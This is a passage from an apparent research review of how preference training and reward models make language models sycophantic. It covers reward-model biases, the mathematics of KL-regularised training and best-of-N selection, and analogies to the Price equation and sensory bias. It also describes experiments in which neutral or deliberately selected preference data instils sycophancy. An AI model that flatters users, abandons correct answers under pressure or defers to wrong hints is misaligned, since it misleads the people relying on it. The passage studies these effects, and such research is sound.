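In the table, the preference data and training method seem to affect the bias more than the base model does. The two larger Skywork models had the same training recipe but different base models, and they differ by 7 points on wrong suggestions. The Skywork and Allen AI models, both built on Llama 3.1, differ by 27 points. These results can't establish the cause, because they cover only a handful of reward models, each tested on its own set of known questions.

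Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it included an expression of doubt. When the right answer included one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The oldest model favoured long-winded answers. The developers of several newer models had tried to remove that bias, but these models penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

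Reward models showed only a weak and inconsistent preference for familiar styles. When Fein and colleagues compared each answer's score with how typical the answer was of a particular language model's writing, the correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and some were negative. The evidence is stronger for language models used directly as judges. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites work showing that their apparent preference for their own writing reflects a preference for text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. It also finds that training after pretraining makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. If so, most of that preference probably comes from pretraining. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a related problem, in which judge models favour a well-known idiom or fact over the answer the instructions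 called for.

### Biases inherited from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide the best evidence that a reward model can start with preferences its human judges never taught it. They had ten leading reward models, each built on either Llama or Gemma, score every item in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", relatively high, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models.

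The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and a gap between Qwen and the other two remained even then. In another team's reward models, a clear gap persisted after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team's method was designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

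Christian and colleagues show that some of a reward model's preferences can come from pretraining. But a preference for "love" over "freedom" is not a preference for flattery, and reward models usually score replies longer than one word. To find out whether a preference for agreement or praise also comes from pretraining, researchers could train reward models on pairs in which the agreeing or flattering answer wins exactly half the time, other things being equal. Any preference that remained would have to come from something other than the raters' choices.

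### Where the network models fit

Reward models most resemble the hidden-preference models in how they learn. A reward model learns to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, and its scores for unfamiliar answers are a by-product. Llama and Gemma also end up with different preferences after training on identical preference data, which fits the observation that networks can learn the same target and still differ in their other preferences. The overcorrection for length looks like peak shift. If developers train a reward model to reject padding, the answer it scores highest may be shorter than it should be. But nobody has shown that this is the cause, and an excess of concise answers among the preferred examples could have the same effect.

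A preference for flattery resembles a hidden preference less closely. A hidden preference is a response to something new, whereas compliments and agreement are common in pretraining text and in the answers that raters compare. If a reward model scores compliments highly because raters chose them, it has learned an ordinary preference from its examples. The inherited preferences that Christian and colleagues found existed before the reward model had learned to score anything, so they are closer to a plain preexisting bias. The same is true of the preferences of people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, who had heard praise and criticism all their lives. Processing bias may explain why people like familiar wording, but a reward model has no feelings of pleasure to monitor its own processing, so a similar preference in a reward model needs another explanation.

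To test directly for a hidden preference, researchers could take one accurate answer and add praise in steps, from none to compliments more lavish than any in the reward model's training pairs, while keeping the length constant. If the score peaked beyond the range of praise in those pairs, that would be peak shift, whereas a peak at the level raters had most often chosen would mean the reward model had learned their taste.

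## How does training turn a slight tilt into a strong habit?

A judge who favours agreement only slightly can still produce an assistant that agrees most of the time. Shapira and colleagues calculate that, in an idealised training run, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by a factor that grows exponentially with optimisation strength. If agreeing answers score just one point higher, training can raise them from 30% of a model's answers to 90%. But if the base model almost never agrees, the same training changes very little.

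### Reweighting the answers

For any one prompt, training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

average score − (1 / strength) × KL divergence from the starting model

The starting model can be a base model, but it has usually been through supervised fine-tuning first. Suppose that training could set the probability of every possible answer separately. The ideal trained model would then have

new probability = old probability × weight / average weight

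An answer's weight is exp(strength × score). Dividing by the average weight over the starting model's answers makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The quantity that training tries to maximise can be rewritten as a constant minus (1 / strength) × the KL divergence between the assistant's probabilities and these new ones. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so no other probabilities do better than the new ones.

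The effect on any behaviour follows from this. Give each answer a number for the behaviour, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. In the ideal trained model, the average of that number is the starting model's average of behaviour × weight, divided by the average weight. Subtracting the starting model's average behaviour gives

change in behaviour = (average of behaviour × weight − average behaviour × average weight) / average weight

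The part in brackets is the covariance of the behaviour and the weight. It is positive when answers that show the behaviour tend to have above-average weights. So

change in behaviour = covariance(behaviour, weight) / average weight

The right-hand side depends only on the starting model's answers and their scores, so in principle a developer could calculate the change before training. The result also covers behaviours that the judges never considered but that tend to occur in answers they like. Soubki and colleagues call this effect trait hitchhiking.

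### A worked example

Suppose a base model agrees with the shopkeeper's 40% in three answers out of ten and gives the correct 36% in the other seven. Agreeing answers score 1 and correcting answers score 0, so the reward tilt is one point. At strength 2, each agreeing answer has a weight of exp(2), or 7.39, and each correcting answer has a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.92. The new share of agreeing answers is 0.3 × 7.39 / 2.92, or 76%.

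This base model's odds of agreeing are 3 to 7, and each extra unit of strength multiplies them by 2.72. The table shows results for base models with different starting shares and the same one-point tilt.

| Base model agrees | At strength 1 | At strength 2 | At strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% |

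Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of one point means that judges choose the agreeing answer about 73% of the time, so an assistant that agrees 90% of the time is more one-sided than its judges. A smaller tilt can have the same effect under stronger optimisation, because only the product of strength and tilt matters in this example. If judges choose agreement 55% of the time, its lead is 0.2 points, and optimisation at strength 15 would also take the first base model to 90%.

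Developers often use much higher strengths than that. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to a strength of 1,000. If two answers start out equally likely, a lead of 0.1 points would then make the higher-scoring one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. Even a very small tilt could therefore matter at such settings, although strengths are only comparable between reward models with similar ranges of scores, and a training run may stop long before it reaches the ideal.

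The starting share matters just as much. The base model that agrees 1% of the time would need a strength of 4.6 to agree half the time, compared with 0.85 for the one that starts at 30%. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of shift in a small simulation with two good answers, where the higher-scoring one started out rarer. Under the formula, the rarer answer should overtake the more common one at a strength of about 7.6. In the simulation, the more common answer was still ahead at 6.7, and the rarer one was ahead at 10.

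For a behaviour that each answer either shows or lacks, the covariance splits into two factors:

change in share = share × (1 − share) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of correcting answers) / average weight

The product share × (1 − share) is 0.21 for a base model that agrees 30% of the time, about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time, and zero for one that always or never agrees. The difference in weights is zero if the judge scores both kinds of answer alike. Feedback training therefore changes how often the model agrees only if the judge is biased and the model's answers already vary. In the judge mapping, the judge's bias determines the direction of the change, and the base model's tendency limits its size. If the model almost always answers 36% whatever the user suggests, even a biased judge will have few wrong answers to reward.

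### The Price equation

This result has the same form as the Price equation, which Soubki and colleagues use to track training step by step. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* writes it in a form equivalent to

average fitness × change in average trait = covariance(fitness, trait) + average change from parent to offspring, weighted by fitness

The covariance is the effect of selection. The last term, transmission, covers systematic differences between parents and their offspring. Soubki and colleagues point out that transmission is zero for any trait visible in the answer itself. For example, an answer that agrees with the user does so whichever version of the model wrote it. If we treat an answer's weight as its fitness, drop the transmission term and divide by average fitness, we get Shapira and colleagues' result.

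The point about judges and variation has a counterpart in biology. Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that the covariance between a trait and fitness equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of a line fitted to fitness against the trait. Selection therefore requires that the trait vary and that the variation be correlated with fitness, as Darwin originally argued. For a trait that is either present or absent, the variance is share × (1 − share), where share is the fraction of the population with the trait.

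Price's equation is true by definition, so the match establishes less than it might seem to. The equation rearranges the difference between two averages without predicting what that difference will be. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to know, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection.

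Shapira and colleagues' result makes predictions because it adds a formula for fitness. *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, which concerns a similar dispute about the evolution of altruism, argues that a rule should be correct and should also separate a model's parameters from the current state of the population. The worked example meets both requirements because strength and tilt are parameters, the share of agreeing answers is the state, and each can be changed without changing the others.

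Predicting several rounds ahead is harder, because selection changes the population and may therefore change the covariance. *A stochastic version of the Price equation* notes that this is not a problem when there are only two types, because the average then determines the whole distribution. In the worked example, three rounds at strength 1, each starting from the last round's model, give the same 90% as one round at strength 3. Real agreeing answers differ in their scores, so a developer who knew only the average tilt at the start could not predict later rounds this way.

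The match also doesn't favour sensory bias over other explanations of mate choice. The Price equation also describes displays that spread because they indicate good genes. Similarly, the covariance would be just as positive if judges favoured agreement only because users are usually right. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives Bayesian updating, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms from the same equation.

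The calculation fits sensory bias better than Fisher's runaway process in one respect, which is that the scores stay fixed while the answers change. In Fisher's process, the preference would change too. But the fixed scores are an assumption, and it fails if developers collect new judgments between rounds from people whose taste earlier assistants have influenced.

### Choosing the best of N answers

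Best-of-N selection has its own version of the theorem. For each answer, let its rank be the proportion of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Then, leaving ties aside,

change in behaviour = N × covariance(behaviour, rank^(N − 1))

A high rank raised to the power N − 1 stays close to 1, while a middle rank quickly shrinks towards zero, so a larger N favours the very top of the range. This formula describes the actual procedure, whereas the formula for training assumes that training reaches an ideal.

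Suppose the highest-scoring of N answers is selected, and every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one. The selected answer then agrees unless all N answers are corrections. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, the chance that the selected answer agrees is 1 − 0.7^N, or 51% for N = 2, 76% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 8. If the base model agrees only 1% of the time, the chance is about 8% for N = 8. A lead of a hundredth of a point has the same effect as a lead of ten points, because selection uses only the order of the scores. Usually the scores of the two groups overlap, and agreement then rises more slowly.

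### From judgments to a tilt

In this theory, the scores get their tilt from the judges' choices. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer to the same prompt, we can calculate the log-odds that a judge prefers the agreeing answer, which are zero at 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of these log-odds over all such pairs equals the reward tilt, provided that the judges' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data to learn them exactly. This follows because, in that model, the log-odds of a choice are the difference between the two answers' scores.

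The condition applies to each prompt separately, so it can hold even if judges favour neither side of a debate. Judges could favour agreement with a user who says a policy works and also with one who says it fails, so a balanced set of topics would not remove the tilt.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why judges might prefer agreeing answers. Such answers may seem more supportive, or the judge may share the user's mistake. The second reason would be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers therefore conjecture, but did not test, that assistants become more sycophantic when prompt writers rate the answers than when other people do. Sharma and colleagues' finding that judges preferred answers matching the user's views is compatible with both reasons.

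Judges can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing a tilt toward it. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, while the other 10% are so bad that they have only a 1% chance. Judges still choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the first group and −4.60 for the second, and their weighted average is −0.09, so the average agreeing answer scores slightly lower than the average correction.

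Human choices may also not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the judges' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07. They prove that the tilt must still be positive if the judges' lean is large compared with the error in the fit. This guarantee can exclude slight preferences. If every probability lies between 10% and 90%, and the fitted probabilities are off by an average of two percentage points, the lean must exceed 0.22 for the guarantee to apply. A 55% preference for agreement, with log-odds of 0.20, is slightly below that threshold.

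### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They took questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and other question sets and added pressure from a user. In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and wrongly suggested that it can. In others, the user challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first. Three reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

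The reward models scored corrections higher on average for most prompts, but for roughly 30% to 40% they scored agreeing answers higher, which is the tilt that the theory requires for sycophancy to grow. This share was similar across question sets and reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Some of that tilt may be a preference for style. The supportive instruction told the model not to admit that the user could be wrong, which probably made those answers more confident. Fein and colleagues found that reward models prefer plain statements to hedged ones. The researchers acknowledge this problem and did not match the answers for length or warmth. Some prompts also had no mistake to correct. In one, the user asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue. Companies often use larger, private reward models, whose tilt might be stronger or weaker.

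The researchers next tested whether the tilt predicts the direction of change. They divided the prompts by whether the reward model scored agreement or correction higher. Using the same reward model, they applied best-of-N selection to a different language model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

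This success is less surprising than it sounds, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The result still wasn't guaranteed, because the researchers had measured average scores on answers written to instructions, whereas best-of-N selection depends on the highest scores among answers that another model wrote without those instructions. So the test supports the step from scores to behaviour, but it doesn't test the step from human judgments to scores. The researchers also found that the second model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. That agrees with the theory, but one pair of models isn't enough to show that the tilt was the cause.

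If the tilt favors agreement on some prompts and disagreement on others, the average could hide a large change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time on every prompt. Agreement scores one point higher than disagreement on 35% of prompts and one point lower on the rest. At strength 2, the ideal trained model agrees 76% of the time on the first group and about 5% of the time on the second. Its overall rate is still about 30%, so a developer who tracked only the average would miss the strong sycophancy on the first group. Mixed tilts might also help explain why preference training reduced capitulation in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo-2.

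### Rare answers with extreme scores

The reward tilt reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. An answer's weight is then close to 1 + strength × score, so only average scores matter. Under stronger optimisation, the weight's exponential growth with score gives the highest-scoring answers much more influence.

Shapira and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose that one correction in a hundred scores 5. The average correction then scores 0.05, so the tilt favours agreement by 0.95 points. If the base model agrees 30% of the time, agreement rises to 39% at strength 0.5. It then falls to 32% at strength 1 and to 1% at strength 2, where the model mostly gives the rare corrections that score 5.

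The reversal can also reduce accuracy. In the earlier example with a few very bad agreeing answers, the tilt was slightly negative, so very weak optimisation would reduce agreement. But at strength 1, agreement would rise from 30% to 37%, because training would almost eliminate the very bad answers, and the remaining agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time. A reward model with a hidden preference for a rare, extravagant kind of agreement could produce a larger reversal. Its average scores might look safe until optimisation became strong enough to find those answers.

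### How real training differs

The theory assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, that training reaches its optimum, and that training can change the answers to one prompt without affecting the answers to others. In a real network, training on prompts where agreement scores well could also increase agreement on prompts where correction scores well. The calculation with mixed tilts leaves out this effect.

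A network may also be unable to represent the ideal probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this problem for rewards that mark each answer as valid or invalid. It predicts that with a weak penalty, the model will concentrate on a few valid answers, because one fixed answer is much easier to learn than the right mixture of many. If judges favoured agreement, an assistant might likewise settle on a few stock ways to agree.

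Training can favour one of two answers even when both have the same score. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, in the ideal formula, such answers keep the ratio they had in the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) analyses training that only maximises the average score. In this training, the push on each answer is its lead over the average score multiplied by its current probability, so the more common of two answers with the same score gets a larger push.

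Suppose that a model gives a correct answer with a compliment half the time, a plain correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. The judge scores both correct answers 1 and the wrong one 0, so the average is 0.8 and each correct answer is 0.2 above it. The push on each answer is its frequency times that difference, which is 0.10 for the answer with the compliment and 0.06 for the plain one. The answer with the compliment would therefore gain on the plain one even though the judge scores them equally, and the push would fade as the wrong answers disappeared.

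Sinha and colleagues found such a collapse in a simple grid task with four equally rewarded regions, where GRPO put most of the probability on one region. They did not test compliments, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model would work against the effect. But if the same collapse occurs in assistants, a habit from pretraining could grow even when judges are even-handed, which is the kind of evidence needed for the model mapping.

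## Can training strengthen a tendency the feedback never asked for?

The model mapping would gain support if a habit grew under feedback that didn't favour it. Several experiments seem to show this. Models have become more sycophantic after training on correct arithmetic, on preference pairs with no visible sycophancy, and on warmer versions of ordinary answers. Some have become better at mathematics when their rewards were assigned at random. Such changes would support the model mapping only if they came from a disposition the model already had, but they could also come from a flaw in the training algorithm or from a hidden link in the data between the habit and the reward.

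### Correlated responses

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Within a few generations, as Soubki and colleagues recount, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears, curled tails and shorter, wider snouts. Biologists call this a correlated response: selection on one trait changes another trait that nobody selected. It usually happens because some of the same genes affect both. Its expected size is

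change in the unselected trait = slope × change in the selected trait

The slope is the average difference in the unselected trait for each unit of inherited difference in the selected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foxes whose genes make them one point tamer have ears that droop 4 millimetres more. If breeding raises average tameness by three points, the ears should droop 12 millimetres more. If the slope were zero, the ears wouldn't change.

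Sensory bias explanations of the preference itself assume a slope of this kind. Animals use the same eyes to find food and choose mates, so selection for noticing red food should also make red mates more attractive. Fuller tested this assumption in two experiments on populations of simulated neural networks. In the first, selection acted on food and mate preferences together. If the two were linked, populations should have evolved a preference for red food and red mates more easily than one for red food and blue mates. They didn't, and the two preferences responded independently.

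In the second experiment, Fuller selected only for food preferences. Preferences for mates of the same colour increased, but only slightly and inconsistently. A conference abstract on the simulations, *Testing the assumptions of the sensory bias model*, reports that the increases occurred only under some conditions. Together, the experiments suggest that a link between two traits can shift one of them when nothing else is selecting it, but does little to resist direct selection on that trait. Fuller's simulations are a weak guide to the size of the effect in a language model, because a language model uses the same parameters for almost everything it does.

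### A reward for correct arithmetic

Soubki and colleagues use the male widowbird's long tail to illustrate trait hitchhiking, in which training changes a habit that the reward doesn't target. The foxes' ears are a better comparison, because the widowbird's tail itself attracts females. In 1982 Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males attracted more females.

Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small assistant model, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Each prompt included a hint, such as "My guess is B." Training rewarded the correct answer, whether or not it matched the hint. The researchers varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and also trained a version without hints. They ran each condition three times.

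To measure deference, they showed the model 512 new questions, each with two different wrong hints. They recorded how much more often it chose a wrong option when the hint named that option than when the hint named another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

| Training hints | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 |
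| Right 10% of the time | 0 of 3 |
| Right 25% of the time | 0 of 3 |
| Right 50% of the time | 1 of 3 |
| Right 75% of the time | 2 of 3 |
| Right 90% of the time | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. Sycophancy appeared only when the hints were more accurate than that, so the reward did favour agreement, even though agreement wasn't part of its definition. Copying a hint that is right half the time earns half the available reward, which may be more than a small model earns from its own arithmetic early in training. The result therefore reflects a correlation between hints and correct answers in the data and doesn't support the model mapping.

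The algorithm probably helped to make the habit permanent. It compares eight answers to the same question and leaves the model unchanged if all eight earn the same reward. A model that copies nearly every hint gives eight matching answers, so training does almost nothing to move it back towards calculating. The model trained without hints reached 99% accuracy on test questions that had no hints, which suggests that it could do the arithmetic easily. Chance also mattered a good deal, since runs with the same hint accuracy ended at opposite extremes.

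A second experiment is more similar to the fox example. Soubki and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. In the untrained model, five of these tended to be active when answers were right (correlations with correctness of about 0.25), five when answers were wrong (about −0.38), and five showed no relation. During training, the features linked to right answers generally increased and those linked to wrong answers generally decreased, mostly within the first three to five of 20 updates. The unrelated features changed little. The direction of change therefore followed associations already present in the untrained model's answers. Nobody knows what these features represent, though, and some may be signs of careful working.

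The Price equation closely accounted for the changes in both experiments. For deference, its estimate of the final change was within 0.016 of the measured one, averaged over the three runs. But the calculation needs the model's probabilities after each update, so it can't predict the changes in advance. Both models were small, and the arithmetic runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Larger models that already calculate reliably would gain less from copying.

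### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave up a correct answer when a user objected. Each test began with a factual question that all the models in the study answered correctly. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to an order to admit the mistake. OLMo 3 gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

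About half of the 260,000 preference pairs came from a method called delta learning, which doesn't need a judge. A large model, Qwen3-32B, writes every preferred answer and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, every rejected answer, on the assumption that the large model's answers are better. Training on these pairs alone produced more capitulation than training on the full set. Training on the other half, in which GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models, increased capitulation less than half as much as the full set did.

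Hardly any of the pairs could have taught capitulation directly. Only 4% contained more than one turn of conversation, and only 11 pairs included a user correcting a fact. Another language model classified 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with a view in the prompt. When just one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The visible comparisons therefore slightly favoured correcting the user, whereas Shapira and colleagues' account requires them to favour agreement.

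Blank and colleagues then swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones. After training on the delta-learning pairs, the student capitulated 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% with the labels reversed, which was well below its rate before training. The prompts, answers and starting model were the same, so a disposition in the student can't explain the difference.

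The explanation lies in what DPO learns when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones. The score that best fits such labels is

score of an answer = log(probability that the large model would write it / probability that the small model would write it)

Training on this score pushes the student to write like the large model and unlike the small one in every respect, including those a given pair doesn't show. Qwen3-32B capitulated 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. If the student extends the difference between the two models to conversations where a user objects, it will capitulate more.

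To test this, the researchers trained 15 more students on answers from different pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. But larger models in the study also tended to capitulate more, so a student could be learning to respond to users as a more capable model does, with capitulation as one consequence. The correlation alone can't distinguish this from a specific transfer of sycophancy.

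The researchers used the models' internal activity to find the pairs that seemed most responsible for capitulation, but removing up to 60,000 of them had little effect. The method's developers had earlier used it to reduce a different unwanted behaviour by 63% by dropping 30,000 pairs. Training on a random 75,000 delta-learning pairs produced the full effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly across the whole set. Six other methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers raised capitulation at least as much as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase.

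Changing which models wrote the answers did reduce the problem. Tülu 3's developers had taken answers from a pool of models and used a GPT judge, and Tülu 3's capitulation rate fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled instead. They suggest using equally sycophantic models to write the preferred and rejected answers. The student models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tests covered only factual multiple-choice questions, so the results may differ for larger models and other kinds of sycophancy.

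This hidden link in the data is more troublesome than a hint that is usually right, because reading the examples wouldn't reveal it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to create a similar link on purpose. The researchers measured how much an instruction to be extremely sycophantic changed a small model's probability of writing each answer in an ordinary preference dataset, and used the results to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. The selected pairs looked unrelated to sycophancy, yet DPO on them made students more sycophantic than DPO on a random sample did, even when the student was a different model from the one used for selection. Blank and colleagues got almost no effect when they selected delta-learning pairs this way, probably because every pair there already carried some of the signal.

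In these experiments, the hidden signal came from whoever wrote the answers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) uses a design that would isolate the judge's influence. A neutral model writes sequences of numbers, and a judge with an induced preference for a particular animal chooses between them, so only the judge's choices could pass the preference on. Using a sycophantic judge in the same design would show whether judges can transmit sycophancy by choosing between answers that contain none.

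### One format out of several

Dispositions are easier to study when researchers control a model's pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematical text and three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM are written in simple Python code, those in OpenMathInstruct1 in a different style of code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 in ordinary prose. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, whatever their format.

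The models nevertheless settled on a single format, often within one pass through the training questions. In one model with 150 million parameters, 62% of answers were at first in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but training soon shifted nearly all of them to TinyGSM. The reweighting formula would predict this shift if TinyGSM answers were right more often, as they usually were in models of this size, because rewarding correct answers also reinforces the format they are written in.

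For a second model, the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The model began with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. But this time training converged on the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and the model ended up less accurate than the first. Neither the starting mix nor the rewards explain this result. The extra pretraining must have changed something else, perhaps how easily answers in that format improve with training.

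Of the results so far, this is the best evidence that a preexisting disposition can determine the outcome even when the feedback favors a different one. But it was an exception, because training usually led models to the most accurate format. A format is also a much simpler habit than flattery. The format that models settled on also depended on their size. Models with a billion parameters tended to settle on prose, even in a case where prose had been the rarest format at the start. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, models still gave some answers in other formats, and their accuracy was about the same.

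### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further by removing the connection between reward and accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Before training, the model's accuracy was 49.4%.

| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
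|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little from the random and wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a habit they call code reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and much less often in the rest. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of the assistant version of Llama 3.1 by 21.6 points, so writing code helps some models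 and harms others.

But rewards set by coin toss shouldn't push a model in any consistent direction, because in GRPO each reward is as likely to fall above its group's average as below it. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to a side effect of clipping, a rule that limits how much the probability of each word in an answer can grow in one update. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%. They argue that this favours whatever the model already does often. When they turned clipping off, the model no longer improved reliably, and individual runs went up or down by chance. In their revised 2026 abstract, they make this their main explanation and add that such gains need not reflect real improvement in ability.

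Other researchers have challenged almost every part of this account. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. It never did so on problems published after Qwen's release. The model had evidently seen many of the test problems in pretraining. When Wu and colleagues trained it on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) identified internal components of Qwen2.5 that seem to retrieve memorised solutions after this kind of training.

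The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the starting scores reported in a number of papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised scores. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse on questions wrapped in a chat format, so some of the apparent learning was just adjustment to that format.

Contamination can't be the full explanation, though. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reported gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another model from Qwen's developers. They also calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful. Clipping does make a model more certain of its answers, but they found that certainty alone doesn't make it more accurate. Their explanation is that a strong model gives fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce.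 *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never used code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the starting model's role. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of main pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun to add more selective data. Both checkpoints trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, so differences in answers or feedback could not favour either one. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination, using newly generated problems that neither checkpoint could have memorised.

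| Who wrote the training answers | Average gain of the earlier checkpoint | Average gain of the later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| The later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The first row is weaker than it looks because one run of the later checkpoint, which went from 13.5% to 80%, accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average. Without that run, the two checkpoints would have done about equally well. In the second row, the later checkpoint's average gain would still be about 12 points without its best result.

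Mao and colleagues also trained a later checkpoint on prompts made of random text. Its accuracy reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs when the prompt kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, but never went above 23% without one. Since the random text contained no problem to solve, the instruction must have triggered a way of working the model already had, which training could then reinforce.

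These experiments support the comparison's central claim that the same feedback can affect two models differently because of what they learned in pretraining. The algorithm still matters because it has to turn random rewards into a change in the model, and luck largely determines which runs succeed. By analogy, a model that already flatters in most of its answers might flatter more after training on uninformative rewards. But the experiments tested mathematics, where the useful habit was already in place, and nobody has run the same test for sycophancy.

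### Warmth and accuracy

Warmth training provides a test with sycophancy as the outcome. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot answers in 3,667 exchanges with people to be warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five assistants, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten exchanges, without using judges or rewards.

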